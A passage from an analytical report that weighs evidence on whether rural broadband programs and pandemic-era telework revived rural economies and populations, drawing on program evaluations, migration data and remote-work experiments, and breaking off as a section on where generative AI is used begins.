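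The 2014 paper has no instruments like the programmer data and others used in the wage study, and its conclusions are more cautious. The economists acknowledged that some unmeasured trait could have led a county both to adopt the internet and to invent more. The data also included only counties with firms of more than 100 employees, so a county that was catching up was more likely to contain a mid-sized city than to be open country. Even so, the study is good evidence that cheap communication can spread skilled work while wages keep diverging.

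### Networks built for rural areas

The 1990s studies measured what firms chose to buy. Public programs are a better test of the access explanation because governments aimed them at places that companies had passed over.

Between 2011 and 2014 the government of Trento, a province in northern Italy, brought connections of up to 20 megabits per second to underserved rural areas. The economists Giulia Canzian, Samuele Poy and Simone Schüller used company balance sheets to measure the effect, according to *Broadband boosts firm performance but not jobs in rural areas* (2015), a summary by the German labor research institute IZA. Over two years, firms' annual sales rose by about 40 percent and their value added (roughly sales minus purchases from other firms) by about 25 percent, but the firms did not hire more people. The economists ran the same test on the two years before the program and found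 no effect, so the connected firms had probably not been growing faster already.

When sales grow faster than value added, purchases from suppliers grow faster still. A hypothetical firm might sell €1 million of goods a year, with €400,000 of value added and €600,000 going to suppliers. After the same percentage gains, it would sell €1.4 million, with €500,000 of value added and €900,000 going to suppliers. If the suppliers are in Milan, most of the extra money leaves the valley. The connected firms may also have taken some of their new sales from nearby firms without the connection. Forecasters assumed that internet access would help firms and so create jobs. Here it helped the firms but did not create jobs, at least within two years.

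*Broadband Internet's Value for Rural America*, an early evaluation published by the USDA Economic Research Service in 2009, found small gains in jobs. It matched each of 228 rural counties that had relatively good broadband in 2000, when it was still rare, with a "twin", a rural county without such broadband but with a similar economy, population density, income, distance from cities and growth in the 1990s. The table shows how much faster the early counties grew than their twins, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance, by a fairly loose standard.

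| Difference in growth | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.4* | 0.7* | 0.9* |
| All jobs | 0.3 | 1.0* | 1.1 |
| Wage and salary jobs | 0.6* | 0.9* | 0.5* |
| Income per person | 1.0* | −0.5 | −1.2 |

If these figures are cumulative, as they appear to be, a county of 20,000 people that got access early had gained about 190 more residents by 2006 than the county it was matched with. Income per person was no higher, and farming seemed largely unaffected. Matching counties on their growth in the 1990s makes this one of the more careful comparisons, but a telephone company may have chosen a county because it knew of a planned factory, which would not show up in the earlier figures. The researchers called their work an initial step and wrote that it did not settle what caused the difference.

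Kolko, who had studied e-mail in the 1990s, later studied broadband for the Public Policy Institute of California. According to *The number of jobs grows as broadband grows*, from the Communications Workers of America union's website Speed Matters, he found that jobs grew with broadband, especially in thinly populated areas and technology-heavy industries. The working-age population grew too, since people move to where the jobs are. According to a Washington Post headline about the study, salaries did not rise. Newcomers may therefore have filled many of the new jobs, which would revive an area's employment and population but do little for the people already living there. The result is also a correlation, which could arise partly because companies prefer to build networks where they expect growth.

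The Broadband Initiatives Program, part of the 2009 US economic stimulus, spent $2.5 billion on grants and loans for rural networks. *Impacts of the USDA Broadband Initiatives Program on Employment and Telework* (Rupasingha, Pender and Dinterman, 2025) compared changes in employment among people living in the project areas with changes elsewhere, using more than 35 million confidential census survey responses from 2006 to 2017. It found that the program raised the share of working-age adults with jobs by 0.85 percentage points.

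All of that gain was in metropolitan areas. The estimates for smaller towns and rural areas were slightly negative, and the true effects could easily be zero. A rural program could help metropolitan residents because it defined rural mainly by town size, while the researchers classified neighborhoods by commuting links. Open country within commuting distance of a city was eligible for the money but counted as metropolitan in the results. The margin of error for the most rural areas suggests that any gain there was below about 0.4 points, less than half the metropolitan gain. The margin for smaller towns is too wide to say much. Rupasingha and his coauthors note that two earlier evaluations of another USDA loan program found a similar divide.

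The share of adults in high-wage jobs rose by 3.6 points, while the shares in medium- and low-wage jobs fell by 1.2 and 1.5. Together these changes make up the overall rise of 0.85 points, so some low-paid workers may have moved into better jobs instead of losing theirs. But the census survey samples different people each year, so the same pattern would appear if well-paid commuters had bought houses in the newly connected areas. Even before the program started, high- and low-wage employment was changing differently in the project areas than elsewhere.

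Working from home increased only in professional services, by 6 people in every 10,000. The researchers could not tell whether every project area got service. If some did not, the results would understate the effect of a working network. Areas with projects may also have recovered from the 2007 to 2009 recession faster or slower than the rest of the country for reasons unrelated to the program.

### A 213 percent gain and 10,420 jobs

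Some much larger claims come from studies funded by the broadband industry. In *Beyond Connectivity*, a report from the nonprofit Center on Rural Innovation, Weinstein, Erouart and Dewbury (2024) wrote that rural counties with high broadband use had business growth rates "213% higher" than similar counties. The Fiber Broadband Association sponsored the study together with NTCA, a trade group for rural providers, and Calix, which sells equipment to them.

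Between 2020 and 2021, the number of firms grew by 0.36 percent in the high-use counties and fell by 0.32 percent in the comparison counties. The difference is 0.68 percentage points, or just over four firms per county. Dividing 0.68 by 0.32 gives 213 percent, which is large because the comparison figure is close to zero. If the comparison counties had grown by 3 percent and the high-use counties by 3.68 percent, the same difference would have been a gain of 23 percent. The report's claim that low-use counties suffered a "572%" greater loss of firms is calculated the same way, from a difference of 1.4 percentage points.

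Weinstein and her coauthors also reported weaker results. Income per person grew by 11.7 percent over two years in the high-use counties and 9.9 percent in the others, a difference they value at nearly $500 per person a year. Jobs grew by 5.9 and 5.1 percent, respectively, a difference that could well be due to chance. Population growth was almost identical, at 0.23 and 0.22 percent. They read this as good news for existing residents, who did not have to share the gains with newcomers, but it also means that high broadband use did not bring people in.

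The study's design weakens its headline finding. A county counted as high-use only if more than 80 percent of its households subscribed and small providers covered at least three times the share of homes and businesses that they covered nationally. The comparison therefore reflects both high subscription rates and the presence of small providers, and is little help in judging the effect of a new broadband connection. The researchers matched counties on income, education, age, race and urbanization, but apparently not on earlier business growth, which the USDA researchers did match on. A county where the number of businesses was already growing could therefore look like a broadband success. The business figures also cover only one year, during the pandemic.

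In Chattanooga, Tennessee, the dispute is over a city-owned network. EPB, the municipal electric utility, began building fiber across Hamilton County in 2010, at a cost of $390 million, including $111.6 million from the same federal stimulus. In a 2025 report that EPB paid for, the finance professor Bento Lobo and an EPB employee estimated that the network had created or saved 10,420 jobs over 15 years. Hamilton County has a labor force of about 202,000. The economist George Ford has criticized the network since at least 2015. In *When Narratives Replace Evidence* (2026), he traced the jobs figure to an earlier paper by Lobo and two coauthors.

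That paper compared Tennessee counties from 2011 to 2015 and found that fast broadband reduced unemployment by 0.26 percentage points on average. The reduction was 0.45 points in rural counties and 0.07 points in urban ones, where it could easily have been zero. Ford makes two convincing criticisms of the report for EPB. It applied the average of 0.26 to Hamilton County, which is urban, and it multiplied that figure by the working-age population, although unemployment rates are a share of the smaller labor force.

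Ford's own evidence that the network created no jobs is weaker. Using a synthetic control built from other Tennessee counties, he estimated that the network reduced employment by 3,749 jobs a year. His statistics imply a margin of error from a loss of about 20,000 jobs to a gain of about 13,000, which is too wide to rule out even EPB's figure. In an earlier study, Ford and a coauthor used census records on individual workers and found no gains across nine measures, including wages and employment. That evidence is better, but private companies already offered broadband in the county they studied.

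Hamilton County is metropolitan, so its results show little about rural revival. The reported 0.45-point fall in rural unemployment is directly relevant, but Ford disputes that too. The original paper used a simple difference in differences, which is unreliable when places get connected in different years because early counties then serve as comparisons for later ones. Suppose unemployment falls by 0.2 points a year in a county connected in 2012, and by 0.1 points a year in another after it connects in 2014. Compared with the first county, the second seems to be getting worse, though the network helped both. When Ford repeated the analysis with a method that avoids such comparisons, the rural effect disappeared. Ford has long opposed city-owned networks, so someone without that record should check his analysis, but the earlier result no longer looks reliable.

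### Whether revival followed access

The table sorts the results by what the researchers measured.

| Study | Firms | Jobs | Pay or income | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forman and colleagues, US counties | Not measured | Up only in 163 leading counties | Up only in 163 leading counties | Not an outcome |
| IZA, Trento | Sales up about 40% | No change | Not reported | Not reported |
| USDA Economic Research Service, rural counties | More business owners | Up slightly | Mixed | Up slightly |
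| Speed Matters, on Kolko | Not reported | Up | No rise in salaries | Working-age population up |
| Rupasingha and colleagues, federal program areas | Not measured | Up near cities, no clear change in rural areas | More high-wage jobs | Not measured |
| Weinstein and colleagues, rural counties | Up slightly | No clear change | Up | No change |

The studies most often find gains for firms. Effects on jobs are small and tend to be clearest near cities, and only two of the six comparisons show population rising. Even a gain of 190 people in a county of 20,000 would be far smaller than the roughly 33,000 people Goldmark's plan needed an average town to add.

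Some of the gain may also come from getting broadband early. In the 2009 comparison, the early counties' income advantage shrank as their matched counties got broadband, and the researchers expected the job advantage to shrink too. If the early counties were drawing firms from their neighbors, universal coverage, the usual policy goal, would remove that advantage.

Supporters of the access explanation can reply that many programs never delivered good service. The Connect America Fund, a federal program costing billions of dollars, paid companies to serve rural addresses. *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund* (2024), an audit of the program, concluded that it had "largely failed to achieve its intended goal." Only 55 percent of the addresses checked could get any service from the subsidized companies, and 33 percent could get service that met federal standards for quality and price. *Impacts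 of the USDA Broadband Expansion Programs on Broadband Speeds* (Aiyar, Butt and colleagues, 2025) found that areas funded by four other programs gained about 2 megabits per second a year in typical download speed. But funded and unfunded areas were already on different trends before the funding, and after adjusting for this, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. If a program did not improve connections, the absence of new jobs does not show what good connections would have done.

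Weinstein and her coauthors report that the share of rural residents who could get internet speeds of 100 megabits per second rose by 49 percentage points between 2015 and 2020. They also report that about 80 percent of households in the average rural county now subscribe to broadband, compared with 85 percent in metropolitan counties. Over roughly the same years, rural America lost population and the gap between rural and metropolitan household incomes widened. Five years is a short time, and the losses might have been worse without better access. But if poor access had been blocking a revival, some sign of recovery should have appeared as access improved.

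The remaining argument for broadband is that it helps where people use it. Broadband Illinois' *Rural Economies Found to Benefit from Broadband* quotes the agricultural economist Brian Whitacre, who found faster income growth and slower growth in unemployment in rural counties where many households had adopted broadband. The effect of adoption is hard to test because households subscribe when they have money and a reason to go online, so rising incomes could increase subscriptions as easily as the reverse. A trial that chose by lottery which towns received training and equipment would give stronger evidence than another comparison of counties where households chose whether to subscribe.

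Politicians have mostly not waited for evidence that broadband causes rural growth. *Wired for Growth*, a hearing held by the House Committee on Small Business in the current Congress, was subtitled "How Expanding Broadband Can Revitalize Rural Small Businesses". The Richmond Fed's *Bringing Broadband to Rural America* (2020) linked rural broadband to more jobs, people and new firms, higher home values and lower unemployment. Studies report each of these links, but few show that broadband came first and caused the rest. The evidence supports the hearing's goal of better rural small businesses much better than it supports a return of population.

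### The $42 billion program

Congress created the largest program of all, Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), in the 2021 infrastructure law, with $42.45 billion for places without adequate service. Five years later, construction is only beginning. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the program's preference for fiber, told states to choose the cheapest suitable technology and made them redo their selections. Quinlan (2026), in *All states and territories secure approvals from NTIA on BEAD final proposals*, reports that the last of 56 plans, from Illinois, won approval in August 2026. Illinois will spend $831 million to connect nearly 143,000 homes and businesses, 68 percent of them by fiber, 24 percent by fixed wireless and 8 percent by satellite.

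The cost-cutting rules left about half of the money unspent. In February, when 50 plans had been approved, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, described an estimated $21 billion as savings for taxpayers (*Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved*, 2026). In September, after months of pressure from Congress, it announced another round for places that earlier plans had missed (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). States received lists of tentatively eligible locations in early November (Neenan, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026). The process should take nine months, so the new grants will probably come in the second half of 2027.

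Michigan is an example of how long the remaining construction will take. Clark reports in *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next* that the state signed its first contracts in late August 2026 and that each company then has four years to largely finish building. Michigan plans to connect 197,964 locations for about $1.47 billion in public and private money, or about $7,450 each. Some companies may not finish, since about a third of winning providers defaulted in an earlier federal program, the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund.

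Nobody can measure BEAD's effect on rural economies before about 2030. Judging by earlier programs, it will most likely raise some firms' sales, improve access to services and add a modest number of jobs, mostly near cities. Spending the leftover money on training could test the argument about skills. NTIA has held listening sessions on training, devices and affordability, but has not decided whether states may use the money for them. Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska wants some of it spent on farm technology, and Michigan's broadband office is considering AI infrastructure, 5G and stronger utility poles.

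### Electricity as a precedent

Supporters of rural broadband often compare it with rural electrification. Weinstein and her coauthors write that electricity brought new factories to the countryside and that broadband may transform it in a similar way. Fewer than 10 percent of American farm households had electricity in 1930, and nearly all had it by 1960. In *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (2017), Lewis and Severnini used the gradual spread of the power grid to compare counties that got electricity early with those that got it later.

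Lewis and Severnini found that electricity increased farm employment, the farm population and rural property values in the short run. It had little effect on the rest of the local economy, which does not fit well with the story about factories. The benefits exceeded the costs even in thinly populated areas. Counties that got power early also grew faster for decades after the whole country had it. The national farm population was shrinking throughout this period, so the gain in farm population may mostly reflect a slower decline in early counties.

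Electricity had an advantage over broadband in rural regions because it made farm work more productive and farmhouses more comfortable, and farms cannot move to the city. Broadband also exposes local businesses to distant competitors, which power lines did not. As Forman and his coauthors put it, the internet "also allows Wall Street banks to reach investors in rural Iowa." In the 2009 USDA comparison, broadband made almost no difference to farm jobs, the part of the economy that electricity had helped first.

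The lasting effect of early electrification is the best argument for patience about broadband. The Trento study covered two years and the USDA comparison ended in 2006, so neither could have detected growth that took decades. The 228 early counties have now had broadband for more than 25 years. Repeating the comparison with the same county boundaries would show whether they are still ahead of the counties they were paired with.

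## Telework in surveys, experiments and the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, employers sent tens of millions of office workers home within a few weeks. Researchers struggle to separate the effects of broadband from other changes because it spread slowly and unevenly, but telework became common almost everywhere at once. For a time, this also removed an obstacle that Toffler had listed in 1980, bosses who did not trust staff they could not see. If the need to be at the office was keeping people out of the countryside, this was when they could be expected to move there.

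The pandemic is a flawed test of how telework affects where people live, because those who left cities in 2020 may have wanted to avoid infection, have a garden while restaurants were closed, or take advantage of low mortgage rates. The years since 2022 are better evidence, because most of those reasons had faded by then while telework remained.

### How much work moved home

Just before the pandemic, Americans did about 5 percent of their paid work at home, by the usual estimate. Working from home peaked in May 2020, when 61.5 percent of working adults did it, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. The figure comes from an online survey that the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis have run every month since. AEI warns against treating the two numbers as one trend, because the earlier one comes from a different kind of survey. The economists also counted people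 working from home at first, and began counting days worked at home only in November 2020.

The share of paid days worked from home fell quickly from its peak and has declined slowly since 2023. In *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) put it at about 26 percent in July 2026. They say the lasting rise since 2019 equals almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace.

Other surveys give lower figures. Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Work from Home*, compared nine surveys and datasets. After they matched definitions and types of worker, the estimates for 2024 ranged from 18 to 28 percent, and they settled on a quarter. Decker (2026), in *How Many People Work From Home?*, argues for about 20 percent, based on a government survey that asks people to account for a whole day. Decker suspects that people who answer online surveys also do more of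 their work online. The online survey's results for restaurants and hotels support this, because about 20 percent of the work there appears to happen at home, which is implausible when so many of the workers are cooks and cleaners.

Decker also argues that the share of remote days cannot exceed about 25 percent, because only about that share of jobs can regularly be done at home. That ceiling looks too low, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* gives a much higher figure for 2024–25. The true share of remote days is probably between 20 and 26 percent, roughly four to five times the level before the pandemic.

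For rural areas, how those days are divided among workers matters more than the total. In the year to August 2026, according to Barrero and his coauthors, 62 percent of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26 percent were hybrid and 12 percent were fully remote. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 10.5 percent of people at work in 2025 teleworked for all their hours and 11.9 percent for some of them. *Remote Work from the Office* (Emanuel and Harrington 2026) puts the fully remote share at about one in four workers, but that figure probably includes hybrid workers.

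A hybrid worker can live farther from the office but still has to commute. Someone who travels 40 minutes each way, five days a week, spends 400 minutes a week commuting. With two days at home, the same 400 minutes would allow a journey of 67 minutes each way. That is enough to reach an outer suburb or a rural county next to a metropolitan area, but not more remote places such as most of Montana. Only a fully remote worker can live anywhere, and only about one employee in nine or ten is fully remote.

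Employers offer less telework than employees want. Barrero and his coauthors found that employers have consistently planned for about 1.3 to 1.5 days at home a week, which is close to what people do. Young workers also telework the least. In March 2026, 6.7 percent of workers aged 16 to 24 teleworked, compared with 25.1 percent of those aged 25 to 54, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *22.6 percent of workers teleworked in March 2026* (2026). Rural counties have been losing young adults for decades, and telework has so far given them little reason to stay.

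### Who moved, and how far

*The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities* (Ramani and Bloom, 2021) opens with another of Gilder's predictions, from 1995, that cities were "leftover baggage from the industrial era." The paper uses change-of-address records to track where people moved. By August 2022, the central business districts of the 12 largest metropolitan areas had lost about 9 percent of their pre-pandemic population, beyond any change expected from the earlier trend.

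Ramani and Bloom tracked individual households' changes of address. They compared moves out of the 12 centers after February 2020 with moves in the 18 months before, and worked out where the extra movers went.

| Destination of the extra households leaving the 12 centers | Share |
|---|---|
| Another dense district of the same metropolitan area | 22% |
| Mid-density suburbs of the same area | 13% |
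| Outer suburbs of the same area | 23% |
| Smaller metropolitan areas | 29% |
| Another of the 12 largest | 9% |
| Rural areas | 4% |

Rural areas still gained about 2 percent in population relative to their earlier trend. Since so few of the newcomers came from city centers, Ramani and Bloom think most came from the outskirts of metropolitan areas. A family that moves from an outer suburb to the next county out adds to the rural population without going far.

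Bloom and Ramani later updated the study with Joel Alcedo of the Mastercard Economics Institute. A summary from Stanford's SIEPR, *For major US cities, the ‘donut effect’ persists*, reports that the 12 centers were still down by 8 percent and that people who left had typically moved no more than 10 to 15 miles. Smaller cities such as Nashville and Cleveland had lost few people from their centers. SIEPR describes everyone who moved within the same metropolitan area as having moved to the suburbs, but more than a third of them had moved to another dense district.

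Ramani and Bloom explain the pattern with a model of two metropolitan areas, a large one with higher pay and a small one, each with a center and a suburb. Hybrid work cuts everyone's commuting by the same proportion. People with long commutes benefit most, so residents move from the centers to the suburbs. Hybrid work doesn't help anyone hold a job in the large area while living in the small one, so the two areas keep their populations. People leave the large area for good only when they work entirely from home. The real economy has both hybrid and fully remote workers, which is why some people left large metropolitan areas altogether and most did not.

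Fully remote workers are 40 to 50 percent more likely than similar commuters to move from one metropolitan area to another, according to *Work from Home and Migration* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). People who like moving might seek out remote jobs, so the study also looked at workers whose employers had changed their rules on remote work since the pandemic began. Those whose employers became more flexible moved more, which suggests that remote work itself was a cause. *Fully Remote Work and Interstate Migration* (Brueckner, 2026) used public census data and reached the same conclusion about moves between states.

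Bick and his coauthors attribute about half of the rise in migration between metropolitan areas since 2019 to remote work. The movers chose places with lower rents and taxes. But the study covers moves between cities, and it gives a reason why a fully remote worker might avoid a small town. Remote jobs are hard to find, and someone who loses one after moving has to rely on local employers. A mid-sized city has many of these, but a farming county may have few besides the school and the hospital.

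A rough calculation suggests how much remote work could have added to rural migration. About 16.6 million Americans teleworked for all their hours in 2025. If 3 percent of similar commuters move between areas in a year, remote work adds 200,000 to 250,000 moves. If each of these movers brings a partner or child, and 4 percent of them choose rural counties, as the people leaving big-city centers did, those counties would gain 16,000 to 20,000 people a year. If the movers instead spread out in proportion to population, the gain would be 54,000 to 67,000. Rural counties gained about 119,000 people from metropolitan areas in the year to July 2025, so fully remote work might explain a seventh to a half of that. The estimate leaves out remote workers who leave rural counties and hybrid workers who move to a rural county near their office. Counting the first group would lower it, and counting the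 second would raise it.

Much of the improvement in rural migration came from fewer people leaving. *Changes to Rural Migration in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Petersen, Winkler and Mockrin, 2024) used postal records for 3,097 counties to compare the three years before the pandemic with the three years after it began. It found little evidence of a mass exodus from cities. The biggest change was a drop in departures from rural counties, and departures were still low in the third year. This fits Toffler's prediction that people who worked at home would not have to move when they changed jobs. But the study did not measure telework, and Americans everywhere had been moving less for years. It also counted small metropolitan areas as rural, so the result covers more than the countryside.

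Telework should matter most in recreation counties, since people who can live anywhere might well choose mountains or a lake. These counties' advantage over other rural counties widened in the first year of the pandemic, when more people arrived and fewer left. Petersen and her coauthors found that this extra gain had disappeared by the third year. Recreation counties still attracted more people than other rural counties, as they had since the 1970s.

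Data on where remote workers live are consistent with a modest role for telework. Planetizen's *New Data*, a summary of an analysis by The Daily Yonder, reports that about 12 percent of workers in recreation counties work remotely, a larger share than in other rural counties, and that metropolitan workers are 75 percent more likely than rural ones to work from home. The county figures are five-year averages that include pre-pandemic years, so they probably understate telework today. They also don't distinguish remote workers who moved to a county from residents who began working from home.

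Evidence from other countries is mixed and mostly covers 2020. In Spain, people left Madrid and Barcelona for mountain villages and coastal towns with many second homes, according to *Understanding patterns of internal migration during the COVID‐19 pandemic in Spain*. *Continuity or change?*, a study of Australia that reviews the Spanish research, notes that migration in Spain had returned to its old pattern by the end of 2020. In Japan, the main change was faster movement from central Tokyo to its suburbs.

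The best foreign evidence on telework itself is *Back to the countryside* (2026), which compares Denmark and Sweden. In Denmark, people who were more likely to work from home were less likely to move from the city to the countryside, and the pandemic strengthened this tendency. In Sweden, remote work gradually allowed people to move farther. Both countries are rich and well connected, so technology alone cannot explain the difference. Danes whose jobs best suit remote work are highly educated, and highly educated Danes avoid rural areas.

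### Experiments on working apart

Employers decide how many jobs are fully remote, and some doubt that people work as well apart. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2025) asked American firms about this in *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View*. Seven percent said on-site work was more productive, and two percent said working from home was. Researchers have also tested this in trials, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of work.

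In the best-known trial, Bloom and three coauthors arranged in 2010 for Ctrip, a Chinese travel company, to let call-center staff volunteer to work from home four days a week. A lottery based on birthdays decided which of the 249 volunteers would do so. Over nine months, the home workers' output was 13 percent higher than that of the volunteers who stayed in the office. About 9 points came from working more minutes per shift, because they took fewer breaks and sick days, and about 4 from handling more calls per minute. They were also half as likely to quit, but less likely to be promoted than office colleagues who performed as well. When the company later let everyone choose where to work, the gain rose to 22 percent, because those who did badly at home tended to return to the office.

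The same company, now Trip.com, tested hybrid work in 2021 and 2022. Half of 1,612 graduate employees, including engineers, marketers and finance staff, could work at home two days a week for six months. They resigned a third less often than the others, and their performance reviews over the next two years were no different. Before the trial, managers expected hybrid work to reduce productivity by 2.6 percent on average. Afterward, they thought it had raised productivity by 1 percent.

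Neither trial let people move far away, but a natural experiment at the US Patent and Trademark Office did. Its patent examiners could already work at home but had to stay within reach of the headquarters in Virginia. When the office began to let them live anywhere in the country, an agreement with the union limited how many could switch each month. Prithwiraj Choudhury, Cirrus Foroughi and Barbara Larson could therefore compare examiners who switched early with others who were still waiting. Output rose by 4.4 percent among those who switched, with no increase in work that had to be redone. This result is the most favorable to the predictions of Goldmark and Toffler, because skilled people produced slightly more once they could live far from the office.

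A trial in India had the opposite result. Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023) randomly assigned newly hired data-entry workers in Chennai to work at home or in the office. The home workers were 18 percent less productive. About two-thirds of the gap was there on the first day, and the rest appeared as the office workers learned faster. Working at home lowered productivity by 27 percent among those who had said they preferred it, compared with 13 percent among those who preferred the office. Letting people choose had improved the results at Ctrip, but the Chennai trial shows that an employer cannot assume the right people will choose remote work.

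Beginners also seem to get less training when they work apart from their colleagues. Emanuel, Harrington and the economist Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Before the pandemic, engineers in the same building as all their teammates received 22 percent more comments on their code than engineers with a teammate in the other building. The gap mostly closed when everyone began working from home, so the extra comments probably came from sitting together. Having even one teammate in the other building reduced feedback among those who still sat together.

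But engineers who sat together wrote less code, especially the senior ones who did most of the teaching. Pay rises were smaller at first for engineers near their teammates and larger later on. A company that looks only at this quarter's output will therefore tend to favor remote work, and may find several years later that it has fewer experienced engineers.

People may also come up with fewer new ideas when they work by video. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav asked 602 people, working in pairs, to think of new uses for a product, with half of the pairs in the same room and half on video. The pairs in the same room averaged about 17 ideas and those on video about 15. The researchers found a similar gap among nearly 1,500 engineers at a company with offices in five countries. Video pairs were just as good at choosing the best idea from their list. A team could therefore brainstorm in person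 and do the rest at a distance, which is a good argument for hybrid work and against moving to a remote county.

Researchers studied the e-mails, calls and meetings of about 61,000 American Microsoft employees in the first half of 2020. Some had worked remotely before the pandemic, so the researchers could separate the effect of going remote from that of the pandemic. Company-wide remote work made employees' networks more fixed and reduced the share of collaboration time they spent with people outside their own group by about 25 percent. Half a year is too short to show whether Microsoft developed fewer products as a result.

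These findings partly support the agglomeration explanation. Distance mainly harms learning and contact with unfamiliar colleagues, which economists think make cities productive, but experienced people who work on individual tasks lose little and may gain. Decker points out that the randomized trials mostly cover easily measured jobs, such as call-center work and programming, so they provide little evidence about managers, lawyers or scientists.

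Office work also involves less in-person contact than these experiments assume. Emanuel and Harrington surveyed 1,835 college-educated Americans in September 2026. On their last day in the office, about 71 percent had at least one teammate elsewhere, and half had no fully in-person meeting. About 37 percent had attended a video meeting whose participants were all in the same building. At one large company, 4 in 10 employees now have their whole team in one office, down from 8 in 10 before the pandemic. If this continues, employers may find it harder to justify asking people to come in. So far, though, companies have mostly spread their jobs over more cities, so the same advertisement might now be open to engineers in Denver, Detroit or Dallas.

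Buckman and her coauthors cite an experiment in which applicants for call-center jobs would accept 8 percent less pay, on average, to work at home. An employer whose staff are equally productive at home could therefore save a lot on wages, as well as on office space. Most employers have not taken this saving, which suggests that they expect remote work to have disadvantages for them or that they have not yet adjusted.

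### Telecottages and moving grants

Rural governments and charities tried to bring telework to the countryside long before the pandemic. In 1985, the Swedish village of Vemdalen opened what is usually considered the first telecottage, a shared building with computers and telecommunications equipment that few households could then afford. Residents could take courses there, use the machines, or work for distant customers. Telecottages spread through the Nordic countries and then to Britain, which had more than a hundred by the mid-1990s.

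Many telecottages depended on public grants and earned more from training and office services for local people than from employers in the cities. Cheap home computers and internet connections then removed the need to share equipment. The telecottages addressed both access and skills, as defenders of the access explanation recommend, but providing a desk in a village was not enough to get companies in Stockholm or London to send work there. An account of a single center cannot show whether its village did better than it would have without the center, so this evidence is a weak test of the forecasts.

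Later schemes sought people who already had remote jobs. The best known is Tulsa Remote, which a private foundation started in 2018. It offers $10,000 to remote workers who move to Tulsa, Oklahoma, and stay for at least a year. Tulsa is a city of about 400,000 people in a metropolitan area of about a million, so success there would not be a rural revival. It also has an airport, universities and many other employers for people whose remote jobs end, which a small town copying the grant could not offer.

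A grant pays for itself only if it brings people who would not have come without it. Suppose a town pays $10,000 each to 100 newcomers. If 60 of them would otherwise have stayed away, each additional resident costs the town about $16,700. If only 20 would have stayed away, the cost is $50,000. If each additional resident adds $3,000 a year to local revenue after the cost of services, the town recovers its money in under six years in the first case and about 17 in the second, provided that they stay that long. In a model by Bick and his coauthors, subsidies for remote workers were not worth the cost when a city could not tell who needed persuading, but were much better value when it could.

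Even a grant that attracts remote workers may barely change the local economy. Okoye, Kwakye and Damoah (2026), in *Remote Work and the Changing Geography of Technology‐Based Economic Development*, argue that newcomers who work for a distant company do not create local firms unless someone connects them with local people and institutions. That is plausible, but their paper reviews other research and contains no new data. A small town may also be content without new firms if the newcomers help keep its school or clinic open.

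### Were the forecasts wrong, or early?

The forecasts of telework itself were too early. The United States reached Toffler's 10 to 20 percent of workers at home around 2020, at least ten years after his latest date, and it took the pandemic to get there. Poppel expected widespread home working in the 1990s, about 25 years before it happened. Both men were right about what the equipment would eventually allow, but they underestimated how long companies would resist telework, and perhaps how useful the office was to people learning a job.

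Pittas's forecast that downtown offices would become "dinosaurs" was early and exaggerated, but a planner who dismissed it in 2014 would have been unprepared for 2020. Between February 2020 and August 2022, the centers of the 12 largest metropolitan areas lost business addresses equal to about 16 percent of their earlier total. Many of these addresses probably belonged to self-employed people who took their registration with them when they moved, and the districts still have plenty of offices.

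Forecasts that telework would send people back to the countryside were mostly wrong, and they seem unlikely to come true with time alone. Gilder expected talented people to leave great cities for rural retreats. When telework became common, most people who left the biggest city centers stayed in the same metropolitan area, and only one in 25 of the extra movers chose a rural area. Fully remote workers moved to cheaper cities more often than commuters did, but they are a small minority, and employers seem to want to offer fewer fully remote jobs than people would like.

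Migration has stayed above its old level, and six years may be too short to judge the forecasts, since people need time to sell a house, change careers and move a family. Bick and his coauthors tried to estimate the long-run effect. In their model, if remote work settles at about twice its rate before the pandemic, the largest cities eventually lose about 0.8 percent of their people, and most of the gain goes to the smallest cities, which are still metropolitan areas. The model has no farming counties, so some of the movers might go farther, but the total is small in any case. A broad rural revival would probably require the share of fully remote jobs to rise several times over, and work from home has been drifting down since 2023.

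*Critical Commentary*, a 2021 paper by urban scholars, made a more modest forecast that proved fairly accurate. It predicted that partly remote work would send affluent people to suburbs and to small towns near great cities, such as those in the Hudson Valley north of New York, and that some workers might accept even longer commutes if they had to go in only once or twice a week. That December, Holt (2021), an economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, reviewed studies of broadband in *Home working and remote rural places*. Holt warned governments not to expect working from home to solve the problems of remote rural communities, because new technology mostly widens the choices of skilled people who already have good ones.

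For many rural counties, the most valuable effect of telework may be that it lets residents stay who would otherwise have left. None of the famous forecasts emphasized this. If the effect is real, counties with good broadband should have fewer departures among office workers in their twenties and thirties. Postal records cannot show this because they omit age and occupation, but census surveys record both, along with whether people worked at home and where they lived a year earlier.

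## Measurements of where AI is used and which jobs it affects

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, began to spread through offices in late 2022, while employers were still deciding how much telework to allow. To measure its effect on places, researchers count who uses it and where, estimate exposure (the share of the tasks in a place's jobs that AI could do or speed up), and look for changes in jobs, pay or output. A place can rank high on one measure and low on another. For example, a college town where many students use chatbots may have few exposed jobs. Heavy use also does not necessarily raise pay. In the late 1990s, the spread of office e-mail and web browsing had no measurable link with local wages.

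### Who uses AI

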